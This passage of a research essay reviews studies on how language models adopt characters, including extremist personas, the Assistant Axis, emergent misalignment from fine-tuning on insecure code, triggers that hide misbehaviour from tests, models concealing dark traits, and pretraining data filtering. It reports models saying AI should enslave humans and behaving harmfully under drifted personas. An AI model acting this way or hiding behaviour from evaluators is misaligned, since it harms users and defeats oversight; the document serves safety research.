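Records of real conflicts can be used to check how accurately models describe what armed groups do. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave models short reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked them to assign each to one of six categories. They compared the answers with those of ACLED, a project whose researchers record political violence around the world. ACLED classifies a clash between armed groups as a battle and an attack on unarmed people as violence against civilians. The test used 1,000 events from each country, half involving state forces and half involving non-state groups such as rebels and militias.

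One study tested four small open models and two that its researchers had trained on African conflict data. The small open models tended to classify events as worse than they were. Gemma 3 4B labelled 18 per cent of battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. The models trained on conflict data made the two mistakes about equally often.

It is harder to tell whether models favour governments. Muki and Owolabi report that in Nigeria, models treated state forces as legitimate 36.5 per cent more often than non-state groups in what they call identical tactical contexts. They also report that AfroConfliBERT, one of the specially trained models, applied the label "violence against civilians" 31 percentage points less often to events involving state forces than to those involving non-state groups. But AfroConfliBERT labelled 97.2 per cent of the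 Nigerian events correctly. Its 28 or so mistakes could have shifted the gap by at most about 6 points, so most of the gap, at least 25 points, comes from ACLED's own labels and not from a bias of the model.

Error rates are better evidence because they account for the recorded difference. When an event in Nigeria was violence against civilians, Mistral 7B correctly identified it 22.5 percentage points less often if state forces were involved, and OLMo 2 7B 12.5 points less often. Gemma and Llama showed no significant difference on this measure, but Llama wrongly labelled events as violence against civilians 17.7 points more often for non-state groups than for state forces. In Cameroon, the differences were mostly smaller, and OLMo's went the other way. The bias against non-state groups is therefore real, but it varies by model and country.

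Adding loaded phrases that made an actor seem illegitimate changed up to 67 per cent of the small models' answers for Cameroon and up to 34 per cent for Nigeria, but hardly changed the specially trained models' answers. The small models' explanations for their new answers were often unreliable.

If a similar bias carried over into role-play, a model playing a member of the Front might treat an attack on an army post as a massacre. He would remember it as a battle, but the model might give him guilt he does not feel or a pride in killing civilians that he would reject. Muki and Owolabi tested only classification, using models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may make fewer of these mistakes.

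## What later training suppresses, and what it can bring back

A chat model that plays a recruiter like Pell badly may have lost the ability to play him well, or may still have it but seldom use it. The fifth premise of the strong claim, that later training leaves a behaviour reachable, depends on which is true. Researchers have investigated this by measuring the internal states of post-trained models and by training them further.

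### How post-training selects a character

In post-training, developers give a model a request *x* and adjust the network to make a preferred answer *y* more likely. To predict what else this will change, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what sort of character would answer *x* with *y*. Training on thousands of patient, accurate answers should make the Assistant a patient and accurate character, even in situations the examples did not cover.

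In its most literal form, this view treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. After *n* examples, the weight of a persona *z* would be:

$$P(z \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Suppose Pell is ten times less likely than a helpful assistant to give each preferred answer. After 10,000 examples, he would be about 23,000 nats behind the assistant. If each sentence in his style added 0.5 nats in his favour, a user would need about 46,000 sentences to make up the difference.

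In practice, models change character after far less text than that. One likely reason is that the examples are much stronger evidence about who speaks as the Assistant in a dialogue than about who might speak in a novel or a forum thread. Training also changes a network gradually and need not follow Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the literal view somewhat too strong.

### The Assistant Axis

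*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured where the Assistant lies among the characters a model can play. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the answers that another model judged to be in character, and separately over answers the model gave as itself.

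In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at one end of this direction but nearer the middle of the other directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles. In Gemma and Llama, the roles least similar to the Assistant included the narcissist and the zealot.

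Moving a model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever role they had been given.

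Something like the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on answers that the post-trained version had written, and the roles differed along nearly the same directions. This result could partly reflect the answers, because the base model read them rather than writing its own. In a second test, which avoids that problem, the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the network had already learned.

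Models drifted along the axis in the conversations about depression and AI consciousness described earlier, but stayed close to the Assistant for up to 15 turns when simulated users wanted help with code or writing. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, although the user's message also reflects the earlier conversation. This fits Grok's behaviour in July 2025, when it seemed to echo whoever had just addressed it.

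Drift makes harmful answers possible but not certain. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn and asked them a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The axis shows how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which character it has moved towards. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

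Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Without special instructions, their models gave harmful answers to 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of a set of dangerous questions. When the instructions assigned a persona willing to help, the rate rose to 65 to 89 per cent.

They also tested a way to tighten the tether, called activation capping. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, *v* the Assistant Axis and τ a minimum value:

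$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula raises the model's value on the axis to τ if it falls below τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The study used three open models without reasoning enabled, none of them among the most capable available, so commercial assistants may keep to their trained character more reliably.

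Ordinary tasks can also bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a dealer in illegal financial information. It gave unethical advice at first, but after several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time. This is only one example, but it supports the earlier suggestion that an agent acting as Pell might revert to the Assistant as routine tasks fill its context.

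### Erased or only unlikely

Most evidence indicates that post-training makes other characters less likely to appear but does not remove them from the network. Arora and colleagues found that unwanted behaviours returned when the context contained enough examples of them. Pushing activations away from the Assistant also produces human characters with names and birthplaces, which would be difficult if post-training had deleted them.

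Post-trained models can write like base models when nothing in the context indicates a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting for a user's message. The model treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem.

The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite. It compares a language model to a market in which traders bet on the next word. Pre-training makes the traders who predict human writing rich, and post-training transfers their money to those who predict the Assistant. The essay argues that the other traders lose so much that the model can no longer generate other kinds of text, and it cites the decline in chat models' creative writing. But quality could also decline if the other characters were still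 there with less weight, and the computer file is hard to reconcile with a complete loss.

On a few subjects, post-training can restrict what a model writes in any voice, not only the Assistant's. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, it changed the subject every time, even though the text was not a conversation with the Assistant. This does not show that the network has lost the ability, because sampling cannot distinguish a very small probability from zero. Grok's posts showed that at least some products restrict extremist speech less effectively.

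### Emergent misalignment

Further training can change the default character as well as suppress others. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to do one harmful thing could make it harmful in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on 6,000 programming examples in which the Assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not warn the user.

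The examples had nothing to do with politics or violence. Yet about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to neutral, open-ended questions were harmful, while none of the original model's were. The fine-tuned models wrote that AI should enslave humans, and they often named Hitler or Stalin when a user asked about inspiring historical figures.

Two comparisons helped to isolate the cause. Fine-tuning produced no misalignment when the same requests were answered with secure code, or when the user had asked for the same insecure code for educational purposes. In the second comparison, the Assistant's answers were identical and only the request had changed, so the misalignment depended on what the code implied about its author.

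The persona selection model explains this. Someone who secretly puts flaws in another person's program is probably malicious, or at least sarcastic or careless, so training on such code makes those traits more likely in the Assistant. But someone who writes flawed code for a lesson on security is following instructions. Developers can use the same effect deliberately by rewording the requests in their training data so that an unwanted answer becomes acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

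The idea that the model treats flawed programs as evidence of a malicious character predicts the direction of the change, but the literal Bayesian version doesn't predict its size well. If each flawed program were even twice as likely to come from a malicious character as from an honest one, 20 programs would multiply the odds of malice by about a million. In the experiment, 500 different examples had little effect, and after 6,000 the model still answered most questions harmlessly.

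The fine-tuned model refused malicious requests much more often than a jailbroken model, whose safety training had been removed, but it gave more harmful answers to harmless questions. On the four grades of emulation, this emergently misaligned model behaves badly by default, rather than doing what a malicious user asks as a jailbroken model does. Betley and colleagues could also confine the change to conversations that contained a particular trigger, so the model would have behaved like an ordinary Assistant in tests without it.

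### How widely the effect occurs

Wang and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because absurd advice can pass for a joke. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary version, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

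Vetter and colleagues found the same effect in four smaller open models. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice in three fields.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

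After fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, no model gave harmful answers more than 0.4 per cent of the time.

Human writing was much less effective than these artificial examples at causing emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web documents that most strongly activated their harmful persona features, many of which concerned villains and domination. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning did so after a language model had turned the same content into requests and answers. Wang and colleagues likewise found that human-written data made a model broadly harmful only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

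The persona selection model can also account for this difference, because a web page about a tyrant is evidence about the page's author or subject, while an answer in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant. But the converted examples also had a model's phrasing, and Vetter and colleagues do not separate the effects of phrasing and format. In either case, training on text about villains did not by itself make the Assistant act like a villain by default.

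Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a trained persona spreads to other subjects in a regular pattern. They compared how often models showed the persona in the subject used for training with how often the models showed it elsewhere. When they converted both rates with the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, the points lay approximately on a straight line. Models of different sizes and families, including Qwen and Llama, shared the same line.

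As a hypothetical example, suppose the line has a slope of 1, and a model behaves maliciously in 50 per cent of medical answers and 10 per cent of other answers. If further training raised the medical rate to 84 per cent, the other rate would rise to about 39 per cent. If developers cut the medical rate to 16 per cent, the other rate would fall to about 1 per cent.

According to Mukherjee and colleagues, changing the learning rate or the length of training limits how far a behaviour spreads mainly because the model also learns less of what its trainers wanted. Training only the later layers can reduce the spread of unsafe behaviour for the same amount of narrow learning. The change of character is therefore not inevitable, since it depends partly on which parts of the network the training adjusts.

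### The toxic persona

Strengthening Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o malicious. The feature was also active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. They could distinguish these models from the aligned ones using activations on a single question, and in some cases the feature indicated misalignment before it showed in the models' answers.

The change is easy to reverse. After training a model on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed its misalignment by training it further on 200 harmless examples. This ease in both directions suggests that fine-tuning mainly changes which character the model plays by default, and doesn't have to teach it either the Assistant or the malicious character again from scratch.

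Vetter and colleagues found more mixed results. Weakening one Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced harmful answers to about 1 per cent in all three fields. But weakening the features that most easily made Gemma 2 and Qwen harmful did not reliably fix models that fine-tuning had made harmful. A single network appears to contain several mechanisms that can produce malicious behaviour, so a developer who suppresses one may leave others.

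### From harmless facts to Hitler

A malicious assistant is still very different from a particular extremist. *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) came closer, with a model that took on Hitler's persona after fine-tuning on harmless biographical facts. Marks and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a model was trained to use archaic bird names. The names implied a nineteenth-century speaker, and the model began to answer other questions as such a speaker would, stating for example that the United States had 38 states.

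Both cases follow from the idea that training data is evidence about the speaker. One fact about somebody's life fits many people, but a long enough list of facts may fit only one. A context can single out an unlikely character in the same way. So a developer who checks training examples one at a time could approve every one and still end up with a model that emulates an extremist.

Training a model on facts about a character can therefore work as well as training it on samples of his speech. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

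The Hitler experiment is the clearest case so far of a model adopting a named extremist's persona through training alone. But Hitler is also one of the most written-about people in history. Biographical facts could bring out his persona because the network already connected them with his beliefs. A model trained on the same number of facts about the Ostrel Front's commander would have to infer his beliefs, and might produce those of a better-known militant with a similar life.

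### Evidence against a simple change of character

If fine-tuning simply replaced the Assistant with a villain, the villain should behave consistently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asking each model whether it resembled a description of a clearly aligned AI system or a clearly misaligned one.

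Models trained on dangerous advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they too gave harmful answers. In ten attempts at each question, the insecure code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65 per cent of questions, the legal model to 92 per cent and the security model to 97 per cent.

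These rates overstate how often the models behave this way in a single conversation. If the ten attempts were independent, a worst-of-ten rate of 65 per cent would mean an average single-attempt rate of at least 10 per cent, and 97 per cent would mean at least 30 per cent. Even these single-attempt rates are far too high for an aligned system.

The models were just as divided when they had to pick which of two answers they would be more likely to give. The finance model chose its own harmful answers 99 per cent of the time. The insecure code model chose its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time, but its harmful ones only 14 per cent of the time.

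Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without changing the traits behind self-description. They also found that the directions in the network's activations for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly independent. But this was true of all the models, so it cannot explain why only some described themselves accurately.

A single consistent character could also produce this pattern. Someone who plants hidden flaws in code would naturally claim to be trustworthy. A harmful character may also sincerely describe himself as good, as the Front's commander would, because he believes he is protecting his people. The results still rule out the same villainous character as the cause of every case of emergent misalignment, and they show that a model's description of its own character is an unreliable safety test.

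Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different personas, on a scale from 0 to 5. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either extreme rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 48 per cent.

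The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75 per cent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, and by 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code. Most of the loss therefore came from fine-tuning itself, although insecure code had a larger effect in every model. The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline.

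The researchers then tested the idea of a new villain directly by having three of the original models answer as eight toxic personas, including a gang enforcer, a xenophobic radio host and a cult lieutenant. These personas rated care and fairness low, whereas the models fine-tuned on insecure code kept those ratings high and raised most of their others. None of the eight personas reproduced this pattern.

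All eight characters in the comparison were openly cruel, so it counts only against characters of that kind. A deceptive character might well claim to value care and fairness. But deception would not obviously lead the character to agree with nearly everything else, so Costa and Vicente's explanation, a loss of moral distinctions, has some advantage here. Their evidence from inside the network is weaker. In Qwen3, activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after harmful fine-tuning. Compared with fine-tuning on secure code, the extra reduction was about 7 percentage points in the last layer and only half a point on average across all layers. Each version of the model came from a single training run.

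Costa and Vicente also cite work by Li and colleagues, which found that models gave harmful answers in a different pattern after harmful fine-tuning than when they were only told to be evil. The two explanations are compatible, because fine-tuning could both make the Assistant more malicious and blur the model's other characters. If it does, a model trained to be militant might be more dangerous than one playing Pell but worse at the subtle parts of the role.

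### Trained characters and played ones

Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, report a different contrast between training and acting. They gave a questionnaire about dark personality traits to a model fine-tuned on 598 examples of such traits and to a model instructed to play a person who had them. The fine-tuned model scored low under standard conditions and high when told that its answers were private, while the instructed model scored high both times. They conclude that the fine-tuned model had internalised deceptive self-presentation.

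We would expect this of a manipulative person, who has reason to hide his character from outsiders. But the actor was told to display the traits and was not told to hide them, so it may only have been following its script. A fairer comparison would also include an actor told to make a good impression in public. The promise of privacy might also have prompted the fine-tuned model to answer in the style of its training examples, without it trying to conceal anything. The result, which comes from one model and one questionnaire, shows that training and instructions can produce different behaviour, but not that only training can produce a character who conceals himself.

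The difference would matter a great deal for Pell, because a recruiter who tells anyone who asks that he is cruel would not recruit many people. Moral RolePlay showed that chat models told to play villains often make them too blunt, and the actor in this experiment had a similar fault.

### Behaviour learned from rewards

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what to write, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the answers it produces. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in narrow subjects, and it too became broadly misaligned. Since a score contains far less information than a written example, they infer that training can easily produce malice, perhaps because the network already represents it.

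The model's written reasoning supports this. Before the training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy" persona. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have selected a character that already existed.

Training can also produce abilities that don't come from human text. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without any human games to learn from, so nothing in those networks came from a character in a text. Large language models do start from human writing, and the evidence on how much they learn afterwards is mixed. In studies that Marks and colleagues cite, models struggled to learn kinds of encryption that were rare in their original data, while small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire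 new abilities from scratch.

Rewards could therefore supply some of what the written record lacks. Pell's sense of when to stop talking was never recorded in a training corpus, but a system rewarded for its effect on people might learn an equivalent by trial and error. It would be rewarded for what works, not for copying his hesitations, loyalties or mistakes, so it could become more persuasive than Pell without imitating him faithfully.

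A system might even pursue a goal that none of its personas has. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that developers reward for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention. Each persona would behave like a recognisable person and need not want the user to stay, but the system as a whole would act as if it wanted that.

Marks and colleagues are uncertain how much of AI assistants' behaviour personas will explain in future, but they give reasons why personas might remain a good guide. Simulating characters is a flexible way to produce purposeful behaviour. Training also tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. And developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show. Marks and colleagues think personas could explain less if developers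 trained models for tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. The training data contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so the network would have to extrapolate from human characters. The essay also argues that reinforcement learning develops methods of reasoning that aren't part of any character, such as generating several answers and choosing the best. A persona can still influence which answers the model considers and which it prefers. But if training on mathematics and programming makes the model much more capable, the essay argues, there is no reason to expect its values to develop as a person's would.

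Some of the essay's commenters reply that motives strengthened throughout training would persist as a model became more capable. They think a model that turned against people once it gained power would have had a flawed character all along, and had perhaps only pretended to be good. Neither side can yet test its prediction on a superintelligent system.

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which researchers could look for by studying how a network represents people who have them. But if the essay is right, a very capable system could do great harm for reasons unlike those of a militant or any other person, and researchers would not find those reasons by looking for such traits.

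## What removing or adding training data changes

Post-training works on a network that has already learned its characters, but developers can also intervene earlier by changing the text it learns from. They can remove harmful text, keep it and add commentary, or add text that shows better conduct. The experiments described below concern biology, medicine, toxic language, harmful requests and stories about AI. None of them removed extremist text as a category, so their results may not all carry over to a recruiter like Pell.

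### Removing whole documents

The simplest filter deletes every document it classifies as being about an unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one to keep models from learning certain biological facts that are useful in ordinary research but could also help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a technical word list, which caught about 8 per cent of documents in the main part of the training data. The strictest version deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the data and cleared about half of them.

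On a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing would score 25 per cent, a model trained with the milder filter scored 34 per cent and an unfiltered model scored 44 per cent. On a harder test that did not let the models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted later training unusually well. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the network's weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing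 knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a network's processing of dangerous subjects.

Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave models 1,000 questions about biology papers, each with the relevant abstract, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both fine-tuned and given the relevant text.

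This weakness would matter more if the filtering were meant to stop a model from imitating someone's writing than if it were meant to keep facts from the model. Somebody who wants a filtered model to use a piece of biology has to find the right paper first, but people already commonly give a model samples of a person's writing to make it write like him. An agent with a search tool might find the samples itself, as Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" posts.

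The protection against retraining may also be weaker for extremism. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, and they think the main obstacle for an attacker would be getting good data. The biology collection and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas extremist groups publish their propaganda for free because they want people to read it.

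### Removing words within documents

A document filter may delete a long news report because of one quotation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

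They then either masked the loss on the medical tokens or removed the tokens. With loss masking, the model still receives the tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Matching their largest filtered model would take about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train it if they had removed tokens, and about one-thirtieth if they had removed documents. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

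Rathi and Radford also retrained their largest filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. Compared with a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed only after pre-training, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text, the model with loss masking 3 times as much, and the model with token removal 13 times as much. Document filtering therefore had a much smaller advantage here than in the biology experiment, though the two experiments used different subjects, different models and a different safeguard for comparison.

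Token filtering would work well for some text about extremists. A developer could cut a recruiter's messages out of a court report and keep the account of the trial. A model trained on the remaining text could still describe the recruiter but would have fewer examples of his writing.

It is hard to identify which words to remove. "Catheter" is a medical term wherever it occurs, but "We have waited long enough" could come from the commander of the Ostrel Front or from somebody at a bus stop. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but the models then learned everything else somewhat less well.

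### What a filter for extremist text would leave

Suppose that a developer has a billion documents and that one in 2,000 is extremist, which is roughly what Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for extremist and hateful text together in Dolma. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the 500,000 extremist documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would leave 50,000 extremist documents. It would also delete about a million harmless ones, more than two-thirds of all the documents it removed.

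This rate of false alarms is realistic, since about two-thirds of the flagged documents that Mattheis read were not extremist either. The assumption that the filter catches 90 per cent is harder to check, because Nikolaev and Mattheis could not count what their classifiers had missed. Some extremist text is also difficult to catch because writers who want to make extreme beliefs seem normal often take care not to break platforms' rules.

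A million documents is only 0.1 per cent of the collection, but most of them would be news, history and the testimony of victims. Mendu and colleagues put pages that discuss hate and violence at 1.2 to 3.5 per cent of web collections. If all the false alarms came from such pages, the filter would delete between 3 and 8 per cent of them. The model would lose some useful material about extremism but still have plenty to learn from.

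The remaining 50,000 documents are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to stop a model from producing extremist characters at all. The filter has reduced the share of extremist documents from one in 2,000 to about one in 20,000. If that share set a base model's prior probability that a writer is an extremist, and each sentence in the context added 0.5 nats of evidence for an extremist writer, the probability would reach 50 per cent after about 20 sentences, compared with 15 without the filter. Even a filter that caught 99.9 per cent of extremist documents would only raise the number to about 29.

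This calculation assumes that the model still learns the character from the remaining examples. If too few remain, it might not, and then no context could make it play the character. These experiments do not show how few is too few, and the number probably depends on the size of the model. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that get past a filter, or from a few examples in its context.

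### Facts and dispositions

The steps of an unusual laboratory procedure may appear in only a few dozen papers, and a model not trained on those papers cannot work out the steps from novels. But cruelty to outsiders appears throughout history, news and fiction, as does much of what Pell does. Novels are full of flattery, the memoirs of swindlers describe how to win a stranger's trust, and histories explain how neighbours came to hate each other.

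A model that had never been trained on an extremist document could still combine these to imitate a recruiter. It would probably get his slang, his doctrine and the history of his movement wrong, because those appear in a limited number of documents. Filtering should therefore make an imitation of Pell less accurate without preventing it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering can durably suppress knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They doubt it can do the same for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without any particular knowledge.

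To test this, they took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), one trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. When they fine-tuned both on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. When they put examples of harmful answers in the context, the filtered model was considerably more likely to comply with the next harmful request. This supports the distinction, but the models were small, and complying with a harmful request is not the same as hating an out-group.

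*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured hateful language more directly. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a filtered web collection, and for some models added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then gave the models openings from the ToxiGen test set, many of them hostile to minorities, and used an automatic tool to score the continuations from 0 (harmless) to 100 (toxic).

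The model whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan posts scored 50 for toxicity, and the model trained on C4 alone scored 41, less than a fifth lower. On a second set of openings, the score fell by about a third without the 4chan posts, from 46 to 31. Some of the remaining toxicity may come from hateful pages that C4's filters missed. The models may also have copied the tone of the openings.

Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering for character traits. They tested only medicine, but they think their results are likely to extend to character traits and to stories about AI systems that turn against people. One of their findings, however, suggests that extending them will be difficult. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused twice as many as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions.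 They explain that medical words were unfamiliar to the filtered model, so it only had to learn to refuse whatever was unfamiliar.

They do not expect the same for toxic text, because a model will have been trained on the same words in harmless contexts. This also applies to extremist text. "Our people", "traitor" and "sacrifice" appear in sermons, sports reports and history books, so no filter could keep Pell's vocabulary out of the training data without also removing much of the harmless text.

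### Keeping harmful text and adding commentary

One of Nikolaev and Mattheis's concerns is that a model which mentions extremist writers and their main texts without proper comment could gradually make those views seem normal. Adding commentary to the training data addresses this concern, and Maini and colleagues tried it on harmful web text in general. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite those in the middle of the scale to explain what was wrong or dangerous about their subjects.

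For example, one web page showed a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short caption and an invitation to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and connects it with racism. The worst pages, scored 4 or 5, became the basis for dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request. These dialogues were then turned into articles that explain the moral reasons for refusing.

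Maini and colleagues then gave every model the same safety training, after which all of them refused almost every harmful request. Differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
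|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model five points worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues infer that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond to it. But the difference is small, and the safest pages also cover a narrower range of subjects.

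The improvements in the lower rows are larger, but they have two possible causes. Each step taught the model about harmful subjects and also added text that a language model had written in the style of a careful assistant. The comparison did not include a model trained on the same amount of text in that style about gardening, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

In a further version, the researchers scattered a warning tag through the harmful passages during pre-training. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This cut the success rate to about 8 per cent. Introducing the tag only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 per cent, so the model seems to have needed the warnings while it was first learning from the harmful text.

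The timing of safety measures during pretraining may have little effect on a model's abilities. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares using them from the start of a 600-billion-token run with training only on safe text for the first 20 per cent before introducing them. Introducing them earlier caused no obvious loss of ability and may even have helped.

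Rewriting would affect describing and voicing differently. If a developer replaced one of the Front's leaflets with a lesson about the leaflet, the model could still learn what the Front claims and whom it blames. But it would learn this in a teacher's voice, and the lesson would add to the writing about extremists, which already exceeds the writing by them. Warning tags leave the original words in place, so a model trained with them could still learn Pell's voice, along with a signal that developers can use to keep it out of ordinary answers.

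### The case for keeping toxic text

Li and colleagues go further and argue that developers should consider keeping toxic text without any commentary. Their reason is that a network with few examples of a trait may not represent it separately from other things. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions that stand for features must overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

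$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

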